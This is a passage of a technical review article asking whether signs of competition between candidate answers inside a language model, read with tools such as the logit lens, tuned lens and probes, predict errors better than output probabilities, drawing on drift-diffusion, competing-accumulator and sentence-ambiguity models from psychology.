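# Internal competition between candidate answers as a signal of error in language models

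## How a language model settles on an answer, and what competition could mean

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time, and it answers a question by continuing the text that contains it. Several candidate answers can gain support inside the network before it produces one. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of such networks, can now read part of this process, and some hope that signs of competition between candidate answers will show when the model is about to be wrong. This hope raises the theoretical question of whether psychology's accumulator models, in which evidence for each option builds up until one option wins, explain how language models resolve ambiguity. It also raises the practical question of whether signs of competition predict errors better than the probabilities a language model already computes for its output.

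Wrong guesses remain common in some of the strongest models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a report by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%. Two Google models guessed far less often. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from the same firm, reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

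*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test behind these percentages, in which models answer short factual questions without search tools and are told to answer only when confident. Each percentage is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all replies that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% applies to the remaining 42%, which means it gave wrong answers to fewer than 5% of all questions. A model that refused every question would score 0%, the best possible rate. The rate also depends on more than how much a model knows. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but their rates were 64% and 81%. A working error signal would let whoever runs a model catch guesses that the model does not withhold.

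### From question to answer

Given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that researchers used for much of the early interpretability work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its largest version has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers.

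The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at the end of the question can come to reflect both "capital" and "Australia". It also contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately and often supplies remembered facts. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds a contribution to it, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

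$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector. Since layers can only add, a layer undoes an earlier contribution by adding a vector in the opposite direction.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" are single tokens with logits of 3.0, 2.3 and 1.2, and every other token scores too low to matter. The softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, turns these logits into probabilities of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

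The software then uses the probabilities to choose a token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable one, "Canberra". Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it produces "Sydney" in about three runs out of ten, even though the computation up to that point is the same every time. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

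Two numbers describe how contested such a distribution is. The margin is the difference in log-probability between the leader and the runner-up, here $\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.3 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. (The difference in logits comes to the same thing, because softmax shifts all log-scores by one constant.) Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the options:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

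The entropy is 0.90 in natural-log units, or 1.30 bits. Certainty would give 0, and three equally likely answers would give 1.10. Distributions with the same margin can have different entropies. A distribution of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 also has a margin of 0.69, since the leader again has twice the runner-up's probability, but its entropy is 1.33.

### Reading the layers in between

The model takes the step from vector to probabilities only once, after the final layer. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT* (2020), took it at every layer of GPT-2 and found that the results often made sense. This is the logit lens:

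$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the distribution often came close to its final form well before the end. After "GPT-3, an aut" the lens first gave "oreceptor" and only later the correct "oregressive".

The lens returns the prediction the model would make if no later layer added anything. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, warns that the top-ranked token at layer 10 may not stay on top in later layers, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applied the lens to models that labelled news items with one of two letters, and in the middle layers the top token was often an ordinary word instead of either letter.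 The study therefore also computed probabilities over the two letters alone. The two measures agreed closely on all its large effects, but anyone who wants to see candidates overtake each other has to decide which tokens count as candidates.

The readout may also fit the middle layers badly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often just returned the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was systematically biased towards some tokens. Its average distribution diverged from that of the final layer by around 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. A candidate that leads early and then falls back may therefore just be a token that the lens overrates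 in early layers. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the sequence of predictions cannot be read as a belief responding to new evidence, because a rational belief does not drift in a predictable direction. Anyone who treats a logit-lens curve as evidence accumulating for an answer first has to account for this bias.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a small trained correction at each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, and applies the readout to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$. The correction is trained to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's own final distribution, without using the correct answers. This can greatly improve on the raw lens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model arrives at the completion "worst" after a phrase about the best of times. The raw lens shows only noise before layer 9. The tuned lens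 shows a unit in layer 3 already promoting "worst", though the word doesn't rank first until layers 9 to 11.

But a lens trained to match the final answer has its own bias. Barez and colleagues note that its readings can resemble the final output, and that it skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. This is a problem for studying competition, because the lens may remove real reversals along with false ones. The commitment layer, the layer from which the final answer stays ahead, can therefore depend on the lens used. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, interprets a layer's vector by its average effect on the final-layer vectors, and works best in the middle of the network.

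A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that makes predictions directly from a model's internal vectors, without mapping them to the vocabulary. Most trained error detectors are probes. Researchers collect vectors from questions whose answers they have already graded and train the probe to predict which answers were correct. The probe can pick up information that no lens turns into a word. Its success shows that the information is available in the vector, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues advise comparing it with a probe trained on random labels, because a flexible classifier can find patterns in noise. Even a probe that predicts errors well may be detecting the topic or difficulty of the question rather than competition between answers.

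The instruments do not fully agree. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) measured how often the right answer was still readable inside a model when the model failed. The logit lens found it in 23% to 42% of failures, depending on the model, a tuned reader in 33% to 43%, and a trained probe in 27% to 31%. A probe with randomised labels still flagged 10% to 15%. The logit lens and the tuned reader both flagged only 36% to 59% of the failures that at least one of them flagged. Whether a model counts as having "had" the right answer therefore depends partly on the instrument used.

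### Three things called competition

Researchers use "competition" to mean at least three things. In a close finish, the two leading answers have similar probabilities in the final distribution, with a small margin or high entropy. In a change of leader, one candidate is ahead in the middle layers and another at the end. In the case of opposing contributions, attention heads and MLPs push towards different answers, whether or not the leading answer changes.

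Direct logit attribution splits the final margin into a share for each component, which is possible because the residual stream is a sum. The split treats the final rescaling as fixed for the given input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the technique as a way to find which components write an answer into the stream, whereas the logit lens finds only the layer at which the answer becomes visible. A margin of 0.69 might consist of pushes of 0.90 towards Canberra and 0.21 towards Sydney, or of 5.20 and 4.51, and the output would be the same.

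Changes of leader can hide behind identical outputs as well. Suppose that a model with 32 layers answers two questions, the capital of Australia and the capital of Turkey. It says Canberra, which is right, and Istanbul, which is wrong, each with probability 0.6. The runner-up has 0.3 in both cases, and a third city (Melbourne, Izmir) has the rest. These are invented lens readings, rescaled over the three candidates:

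| Layer | Canberra (given) | Sydney | Istanbul (given) | Ankara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 24 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 28 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 32 (output) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Both questions have the same top probability, margin and entropy, and the same value for anything else calculated from the sizes of the final probabilities. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, state the general rule that no method that reads only the output can distinguish two internal states that lead to the same output but differ in the thing one wants to predict. A method that reads the layers could distinguish the two questions here by flagging every answer that takes the lead after layer 28.

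A close finish is a property of the full output distribution, so it cannot add information to that distribution, though it may still predict errors very well. Only a change of leader or opposing contributions could add information. Even a late change of leader may not help detect errors, because it may often leave a narrow margin, in which case it adds little to what the output already shows. It can also just as well be a correction. In one example from *interpreting GPT*, GPT-2 correctly repeats the word "plasma" from the preceding sentence, but the word becomes the top candidate only in the very last layers. A rule that treated late arrivals as errors would have flagged this correct prediction.

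Some measures of competition can only be computed when the right answer is available. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracks a "truth margin" at each layer, the logit of the right answer minus that of its highest-scoring rival, and compares how much attention and the MLPs change it. This margin is suitable for analysing errors after the fact, but an error detector in use has no access to the right answer and has to use the gap between the leading candidates instead.

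### What counts as better than output probabilities

Most studies score an error signal by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random error above a random correct answer. Suppose a signal gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one wrong and one correct answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would not change it. A high AUROC therefore does not show that a score of 0.9 means a 90% risk of error.

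The claim that an internal signal predicts errors better than output probabilities can then mean different things. The weakest version compares the signal only with the top probability, which doesn't show how the rest is distributed. A top probability of 0.6 could leave one rival at 0.4 or ten rivals at 0.04 each. The internal signal might do better only because it tracks the margin between the top two answers, which can be computed directly from the output probabilities.

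A stricter test compares the signal with the whole output distribution, using its entropy and margin or a classifier trained on many logits. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object, and trained probes to recover facts about the image from different parts of the computation. The probes recovered nearly everything from the internal vectors. From the top two logits they recovered mainly information relevant to the answer, such as noise in the image. With more logits they recovered more, including properties of the object that the question had not mentioned. The probes targeted image properties rather than errors, but the lesson that two logits are a poor proxy for the whole output still applies. Many commercial interfaces expose only the top 20 logits, which limits what an outside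 user can compare.

Under the strictest standard, the competition signature must improve on a classifier that already combines every useful signal from the output, such as top probability, margin, entropy and agreement between repeated samples. To test this, one trains a second classifier with the signature added and compares the two on new questions. A signal can pass with a lower AUROC than the output probabilities if it catches errors they miss. Even a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee that it will improve on the combined classifier.

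Liang and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design, adding features in stages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, features based on the meanings of sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token distributions raised it to 0.884, and then adding internal vectors raised it to 0.908. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, adding internal vectors raised it only from 0.803 to 0.807. The internal vectors as a whole produced a modest gain on TriviaQA, but the comparison does not show how much of that gain, if any, comes from rival answers.

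### Ambiguity and ignorance

Competition between answers does not always signal an error. Jackson and colleagues screened their questions for ambiguity, and one they revised was "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" That question has several defensible answers, and a well-informed model should divide its probability among them. The revised version specifies the Privy Council case decided in 2020, which leaves one answer. If the model's probability still spreads over several cases, the likely explanation is ignorance, meaning that the model has no reliable answer. The distribution could be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for both versions, but the model should ask what the user meant by the first and look up the answer to the second or decline to give one. Even after this screening, Artificial Analysis (2026) again revised ambiguous or erroneous questions for the version of the test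 that produced the 2026 figures.

Statisticians similarly distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which more learning would not remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which it would. Liang and colleagues point out that the boundary depends on what one holds fixed. In the court case, for example, adding a date and a court turns a question with no single answer into one that a better-informed model would get right. Different wordings of the same answer can also compete. "10 cents" and "$0.10" compete for probability as strings of tokens but mean the same thing, so token entropy can be high even when the answer is settled.

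A model can also give a wrong answer high probability. These confident errors are harder to detect because no other answer comes close in probability. Liang and colleagues give the example of a mathematics question on which the sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, while the internal vector lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. This is a single example from a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

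## Psychological models of competing choices and their predictions for language models

Psychologists built accumulator models to explain choices that take about a second, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. They observe only which option a person chose and how long the choice took, and from many such choices they infer how support for each option grew. Interpretability researchers can read the layers between question and answer, but every answer takes the same number of layers, so that number can't serve as a response time. The psychological models can still help them because each one specifies exactly how a decision process ends on the wrong option.

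### The drift-diffusion model

Roger Ratcliff proposed the drift-diffusion model in 1978, and Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, review the work that followed. The model has a single running total $x$, the evidence for one option minus the evidence for the other. The total starts between two boundaries, and the person responds when it reaches one of them. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, write its change over a short time as

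$$dx = A\,dt + c\,dW$$

Here $A$ is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence builds up for the correct option, and $c\,dW$ is random noise of strength $c$. The total starts at 0, the boundary for the correct option is at $z$ and the boundary for the wrong one is at $-z$. In this basic version only noise causes errors. It sometimes carries the total to the wrong boundary even though the evidence favours the right one. The error rate and the mean decision time are

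$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{1}{1+e^{2Az/c^2}}, \qquad \mathrm{DT} = \frac{z}{A}\tanh\frac{Az}{c^2}$$

With $A$, $c$ and $z$ all equal to 1, the model errs on 12% of trials and takes 0.76 time units on average. Halving the drift, as a harder stimulus would, raises the error rate to 27% and the mean time to 0.92. If the drift stays at 1 and the boundaries move out to 2, the error rate falls to 2% and the mean time rises to 1.93. A slow response can therefore come from weak evidence or from caution.

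In the basic model, wrong responses take as long on average as right ones, so slowness in itself is not a sign of error. The average times differ only when the model's settings vary from trial to trial. If the drift varies, errors are slower, because most of them come from trials with weak evidence. If the starting point varies, errors are faster, because they tend to come from trials that start near the wrong boundary. Bogacz and colleagues found both patterns in one person who judged the direction of moving dots. In a block where this person favoured speed, the fitted boundary was 0.16, barely outside the range of starting points (0.14), and errors were fast. In a block with an extra delay after every error, the boundary was 0.26 and errors were slow.

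Experimenters can also set the response time by signalling when the participant must answer. In this "interrogation" version of the task, the psychological model picks whichever option the total favours at that moment. A language model resembles this version because it produces scores after its last layer, however close the candidates are. A person who waits for the total to reach a boundary takes longer on hard questions but always finishes with the same total. If the stopping time is fixed, hard questions end with a smaller total instead. A small final margin is therefore a language model's closest counterpart to a slow human response.

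### The leaky competing accumulator

In *The time course of perceptual choice* (2001), Marius Usher and James McClelland gave each option an accumulator of its own. They took two features from the behaviour of neurons. Activity leaks away unless input sustains it, and each accumulator inhibits the other. Bogacz, Usher and colleagues (2012), in *Extending a biologically inspired model of choice*, give the linear form for two options:

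$$dy_1 = (I_1 - k y_1 - w y_2)\,dt + c\,dW_1$$
$$dy_2 = (I_2 - k y_2 - w y_1)\,dt + c\,dW_2$$

$I_1$ and $I_2$ are the inputs, $k$ is the leak and $w$ is the strength of inhibition. (The original model also keeps activity from falling below zero.)

To see how this relates to drift-diffusion, subtract the second equation from the first and write $D = y_1 - y_2$. The leak terms give $-kD$. The inhibition terms give $-wy_2 + wy_1$, which is $+wD$. The result is

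$$dD = \left[(I_1 - I_2) + (w-k)D\right]dt + c\,(dW_1 - dW_2)$$

When inhibition equals leak, the middle term vanishes. The difference then grows at the constant rate $I_1 - I_2$, plus noise, which is the drift-diffusion equation. The difference between two accumulators that inhibit each other can thus behave like a single running total.

Without noise, if the inputs are 1.2 and 1.0 and leak and inhibition are both 0.2, the difference between the accumulators grows by 0.2 per time unit and reaches 2.0 after 10 units. The losing accumulator rises to about 1.9 by time 6. It then falls to 1.7 by time 10, although its input is constant, because the winner inhibits it more strongly as the winner grows.

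If inhibition is 0.25 and leak only 0.15, the difference feeds its own growth:

$$D(t) = \frac{I_1 - I_2}{w-k}\left(e^{(w-k)t}-1\right) = 2\left(e^{0.1t}-1\right)$$

After 10 units, the difference is 3.4 instead of 2.0. With the two values swapped, it reaches only 1.3 and can never exceed 2.0. The last row of the table shows the case with neither leak nor inhibition.

| Leak | Inhibition | $y_1$ at time 10 | $y_2$ at time 10 | Difference |
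|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The balance between leak and inhibition also determines whether the right option can overtake a wrong one that starts ahead. If the wrong option has a head start of 1.0, the right option overtakes it after 5 time units when leak and inhibition are equal, and after about 7 when inhibition is 0.25 and leak is 0.15. If the head start is 2.5, the right option still overtakes it after 12.5 units when leak and inhibition are equal, but never does with the stronger inhibition. In that case, any head start above 2.0 lets the wrong option suppress the right one faster than the right one's stronger input can raise it.

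Early evidence therefore counts for more when inhibition exceeds leak, and late evidence does when leak exceeds inhibition. Usher and McClelland tested this in people by varying when evidence for each option arrived. According to Bogacz and colleagues, some participants gave more weight to early evidence, some to late evidence, and some weighted the two equally.

### Independent racers

Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, simplified the other models by removing inhibition between options, leak and noise during a decision. In their linear ballistic accumulator, accumulator $i$ starts at a random level $k_i$ (here $k$ is not a leak), rises in a straight line at a random rate $d_i$ and reaches the threshold $b$ at time $(b-k_i)/d_i$. The first accumulator to reach the threshold determines the response, so the starting levels and rates fix the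 outcome once a trial has begun.

One of their examples is deciding whether the letter string "SIRF" is a word. Suppose that the threshold is 10, that "non-word" starts at 2 and gains 2.0 per time unit, and that "word" starts at 5 and gains 1.5. "Non-word" would reach the threshold at time 4, but "word" reaches it at 3.3 because it started higher, so the person answers wrongly even though the evidence for "non-word" is stronger. A wrong response can also win because its rate happened to be higher on that trial.

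This simple model accounted for the main patterns in five earlier experiments, including the shapes of the response-time distributions and the relative speed of errors. So variation between decisions can be enough to explain data that psychologists usually attribute to noise and inhibition within a decision.

It is even harder to tell whether candidates inhibit each other in a system that answers at a fixed time. The last row of the table is a race without noise, and it has the same difference of 2.0 as the balanced competing accumulators. The softmax function depends only on differences between logits, so if these were the only two candidates, it would give the leader a probability of 0.88 in both cases. A language model's output probabilities therefore cannot show whether its candidate answers inhibited each other or grew independently.

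### Competing readings of a sentence

Psychologists of language have had a similar debate over competition and racing. A reader who has seen "The crook arrested" may expect the crook to arrest someone. But the sentence could also continue "by the detective was guilty of taking bribes", where the crook is the one arrested, a structure called a reduced relative clause. McRae, Spivey-Knowlton and Tanenhaus (1998), in *Modeling the Influence of Thematic Fit (and Other Constraints)*, modelled the two readings as competing alternatives that draw support from several sources at once, including how often such openings begin a main clause, how often the verb form is a passive participle, and whether crooks typically arrest people or get arrested.

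Each cycle of the model has three steps. Let $S_{c,a}$ be the support that source $c$ gives reading $a$, and let $w_c$ be the weight of the source:

$$\hat S_{c,a} = \frac{S_{c,a}}{\sum_b S_{c,b}}, \qquad I_a = \sum_c w_c \hat S_{c,a}, \qquad S_{c,a} \leftarrow \hat S_{c,a}\,(1 + w_c I_a)$$

The first step makes each source's support sum to 1. The second adds up the support for each reading, and the third returns some of that total to the sources, so that a leading reading strengthens the sources that favour it. With the average values for nouns like "crook", the reduced relative starts at 0.430 and drops to 0.425 after one cycle. This small disadvantage grows over many more cycles until the reduced relative clearly loses. The process ends when one reading reaches a criterion, and reading time rises with the number of cycles, so evenly balanced support should slow the reader down.

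For sentence completions, McRae and colleagues instead stopped the model after a set number of cycles and treated each reading's activation at that point as the share of people who would choose it. After 20 to 40 cycles, the model gave 22.0% reduced relatives for openings like "The crook arrested" and 2.7% for those like "The cop arrested". Students who completed the fragments produced 22.4% and 1.0%. This agreement is weak evidence because the weights came from the same completions. They then kept the weights and predicted reading times in a new experiment. The competition model matched the pattern of reading times more closely than versions in which readers first commit to a structure and consult meaning later.

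The unrestricted race model predicts the opposite, that an ambiguous sentence is faster to read than one that permits a single reading. In this model, the reader builds both readings in parallel and adopts the first one to finish, and neither slows the other. Suppose that each reading takes 400 or 800 milliseconds with equal probability, for an average of 600. When the sentence permits both, the first to finish takes 500 on average, because both are slow in only one case out of four.

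Roger van Gompel and colleagues found results that favour the race model. In *Reanalysis in sentence processing* (2001), they tracked eye movements over sentences with no initial bias towards either interpretation. Readers had more difficulty when the meaning ruled out one interpretation than when both remained possible. *Evidence against competition during syntactic ambiguity resolution* (2005) reported that sentences that stayed ambiguous to the end were no harder to read than sentences with only one possible structure.

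Green and Mitchell, in *Absence of real evidence against competition during syntactic ambiguity resolution*, ran simulations of a leading competition model and found that its predictions differed markedly from those its critics had attributed to it. They concluded that the reading data remained compatible with competition. *In defense of competition during syntactic ambiguity resolution* (Vosse and Kempen, 2009) also defended this view. Logačev (2014), in *Underspecification and Parallel Processing in Sentence Comprehension*, obtained evidence for a race from German readers, but a further experiment showed that the task affected how people handled ambiguity, which the race model does not allow. Logačev proposed that readers sometimes stop at the first interpretation and sometimes wait for all of them. In the example above, waiting for both interpretations would take 700 milliseconds on average,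 so the same parallel process could make ambiguity appear to speed up or slow down reading.

This history matters for research on language models because two readings of a sentence can both gain support without slowing the reader, and the reader can slow down without either reading inhibiting the other. The later tests of language models on ambiguous sentences therefore have to measure the candidate readings themselves instead of inferring competition from delays.

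### From competition to an error signal

Accumulator models explain errors, but people also need some way to notice them. Douglas Vickers, who developed an early race model, proposed that confidence is the balance of evidence, which is the winner's total minus the loser's at the moment of decision. This balance is the same quantity as the margin. In the "SIRF" example, "word" wins with 10 when "non-word" has 8.7, so the balance is only 1.3. If "non-word" had 4 instead, the balance would be 6 and the person would feel more confident. A drift-diffusion model has only one running total, which always has the same value when it stops at a given boundary, so its account of confidence must also use the decision time or later evidence.

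In 2001, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed a different measure, for a brain system that monitors conflict between responses. They multiplied the activations of each pair of competing responses, weighted the product by the strength of inhibition between them, and added up the results for all pairs. For two responses, conflict is proportional to the product of their activations. Activations of 0.5 and 0.5 give a product of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09.

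The product carries something the margin does not. Two strong responses at 0.9 each have a conflict of 0.81, and two weak ones at 0.1 each have a conflict of 0.01, though the margin is zero in both cases. That would be a useful way to distinguish a question with two good answers from one to which the model knows no answer. But the distinction disappears if one first rescales the two activations to sum to 1, because both pairs become 0.5 and 0.5. For two candidates whose probabilities sum to 1, conflict is $p(1-p)$, which ranks questions exactly as the top probability does. With more candidates and equal weights, it is

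$$\sum_{i<j} p_i p_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\right)$$

For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 this gives 0.27. Conflict computed from the final probabilities is thus a measure of spread, like entropy, and cannot add information to the full output distribution. Using raw logits doesn't solve the problem, because they have no natural zero from which to measure activation. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

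Nick Yeung, Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen extended the theory in 2004 to explain how people notice a slip just after making it. The brain continues to process the stimulus after the response. After an error, this processing activates the correct response while the wrong one is still active, so conflict peaks after the response, whereas on correct trials it peaks before. The "SIRF" race shows why this could work. "Word" wins at time 3.3, but if both accumulators kept going, "non-word" would catch up at time 6 and then move ahead.

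In Yeung's account, evidence from the original stimulus continues to arrive after a person responds. A language model has no layers left after the one that produces its scores, so the nearest equivalent is the text it writes next, when it processes the question again together with its own answer. The two differ because the model's answer is now part of the input and may influence what follows.

### How well the models fit a transformer

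The transformer is the network design behind the language models in question. The natural mapping treats its layers as moments in time, the logits of candidate answers as accumulators and softmax as the normalisation between them. The residual stream makes the mapping plausible, because it is a running sum. If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the unembedding vectors of two candidates, the logit lens gives their margin at layer $\ell$ as

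$$m_\ell = (u_a - u_b)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

If the rescaling stayed constant, each layer would add an increment to the margin, much as each moment adds evidence in the drift-diffusion model. But the rescaling divides by the size of the vector, which usually grows from layer to layer. When the vector doubles in size, an earlier contribution counts for half as much. This acts like a leak, although the contribution is still in the stream.

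The analogy is weaker for time. The drift-diffusion model assumes that the same kind of evidence arrives at a steady rate, but every layer of a transformer has its own weights and can do a different job. Ratcliff and McKoon also restrict the model to single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds. Answering "What is the capital of the country that contains the Bosphorus?" takes two stages. Later layers can hardly favour Ankara until earlier ones have identified Turkey, so the answer may emerge late even if it has no strong competitor.

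Another difficulty is that logit-lens readings drift predictably. In the drift-diffusion model, the running total is proportional to the log of the likelihood ratio, which is how an ideal observer would weigh the evidence, and the predictable drift makes the readings fall short of that standard.

Softmax can also make one candidate appear to inhibit another. Suppose "Sydney" keeps a logit of 2.3 across several layers while "Canberra" rises from 2.3 to 3.0. Sydney's probability, rescaled over the two cities, falls from 0.50 to 0.33, though nothing has acted on Sydney. In the sentence model of McRae and colleagues, the normalised values influence the next cycle, whereas lens probabilities are never passed to the language model's next layer. Plots of logits are therefore a better guide to competition than plots of probabilities, as long as they show both candidates.

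An ordinary transformer lacks three ingredients of the psychological models. One is a stopping threshold. The transformer runs through all its layers however far ahead the leading answer is. The commitment layer differs from a decision time because processing does not stop there, and a later layer could still have changed the result. Researchers can identify that layer only afterwards, by working back from the final answer.

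Language models also lack noise. Apart from small numerical differences between runs, nothing random happens before sampling. The linear ballistic accumulator comes closest to this, but even it draws new starting levels and rates for each trial, whereas in a language model these can change only if the question or its wording changes. In the basic drift-diffusion model, errors occur when noise overrides evidence that favours the right answer, so asking again would often help. A language model that ranks a wrong answer first will do so every time it gets the same input. If its layers consistently push towards the wrong answer, that answer can lead from the start and finish with a large margin, leaving no sign of competition for a detector to find.

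Language models also lack explicit inhibition, since no fixed connection makes one answer suppress another. Training can still produce attention heads or MLPs that respond to one candidate by suppressing its rival, but only an intervention on the rival can distinguish this from two candidates that grow independently.

Accumulator models fit language models more naturally when the time steps are successive pieces of text rather than layers. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and language models choose among four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 rounds of sampling, the player had to name the biased button. The researchers fitted a memory parameter $\beta$. When $\beta$ is positive, evidence from round $u$ has weight $e^{-\beta(t-u)}$ at round $t$, so with a $\beta$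 of 0.1, evidence from ten rounds ago keeps 37% of its weight. A negative $\beta$ favours early evidence, as inhibition does when it exceeds leak. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the internal vectors tracked the changes that the fitted model predicted from round to round. This is good evidence that an accumulator model can describe how a language model combines successive observations, but it does not show that candidate answers accumulate from layer to layer within a single answer.

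*Rethinking Human-like Translation Strategy* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies drift-diffusion even more loosely, to machine translation. Its program prompts GPT-3.5 for one translation after another and compares the quality score of each with that of a fixed translation from Microsoft Translator. It adds up the differences until the sum crosses a boundary or the prompts run out. The method improved translations in most of the language pairs tested, but because the accumulation takes place outside GPT-3.5, the results give no evidence about competition inside it.

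### Five predictions

Despite these gaps, the psychological models lead to predictions that researchers can test in a language model. Some of these predictions need more assumptions than the analogy with human choice suggests.

1. A tempting rival leads early. On questions with a popular wrong answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia, that answer should often be ahead in the early or middle layers, even when the model finally answers correctly. This is the head start of the race models. A lens that overrates common words would produce the same pattern, so a fair test has to compare the word's score with its score on questions where it is not tempting. The layer-by-layer studies take this up.

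2. Hard items are settled later. In people, weak evidence takes longer to reach a boundary. Without noise or a boundary, weak evidence alone is not enough: an answer that gains 0.02 per layer on its rival leads from the first layer, just like one that gains 0.2. It settles late only if the rival had a head start or if the direction of the evidence changed. Overcoming a head start of 1.0 takes 5 layers at 0.2 per layer, but 20 layers at 0.05. Late settling need not mean error either. If questions differ mainly in the strength of their evidence, late answers should be wrong more often. If they differ mainly in the rival's head start, many errors will be early leaders that the right answer never overtook.

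3. Errors show smaller margins. Suppose a drift-diffusion process stops at a fixed time, and its drift is equally likely to be $A$ or $-A$. The log-odds that the leading option is correct are then $2A|x|/c^2$. With $A$ and $c$ both 1, a total of 0.5 gives a 73% chance of being correct and a total of 2 gives 98%. The corresponding margin in a language model is already part of its output, so confirming this prediction would not show that internal signals add anything.

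4. Weakening the rival repairs errors. Let the right answer gain 0.2 per layer over ten layers against a rival with a head start of 2.5. It finishes 0.5 behind. Taking 1.0 away from the rival puts it 0.5 ahead. A race without inhibition predicts this repair as well. If the rival was inhibiting the right answer, the right answer's own logit should also rise in the layers after the intervention. And if inhibition exceeds leak, an early intervention should have a larger effect than a late one. With the values of 0.25 and 0.15 used above, intervening ten steps before the end multiplies the effect on the final difference by 2.7.

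5. The history adds information to the final state. On this prediction depends the claim that layer readings can detect errors that the output does not reveal, and the simplest model contradicts it. In a drift-diffusion process with a constant drift and a neutral start, the total at a fixed time contains all the evidence, and the path by which it got there adds nothing. The path becomes useful if early evidence has leaked away or if one answer had a head start unrelated to the evidence. An answer that finishes 1.0 ahead after ten layers may have started level and gained 0.1 per layer, or it may have started 3.0 ahead and lost 0.2 per layer. The second is more suspect, although the final margin is the same. Human choices offer a partial parallel. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, fitted a drift-diffusion model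 to 100 choices per person between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, and predicted 40 further choices with an average error rate of 6%. Including response times improved the predictions over a model fitted to choices alone. But a bare choice does not show how close the decision was, whereas the output distribution of a language model does, so layer readings have a harder baseline to beat.

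## Behavioural experiments on evidence, interference and confidence

Psychologists test accumulator models by controlling the evidence people receive and recording what they choose. Researchers can run the same experiments on language models, with thousands of trials and output probabilities that show how close each choice was. Even if a language model responds to evidence, conflict or uncertainty much as people do, its behaviour is evidence of competition between answers only if a simpler account, such as a single graded value for the evidence, would predict something different.

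### Adding up evidence

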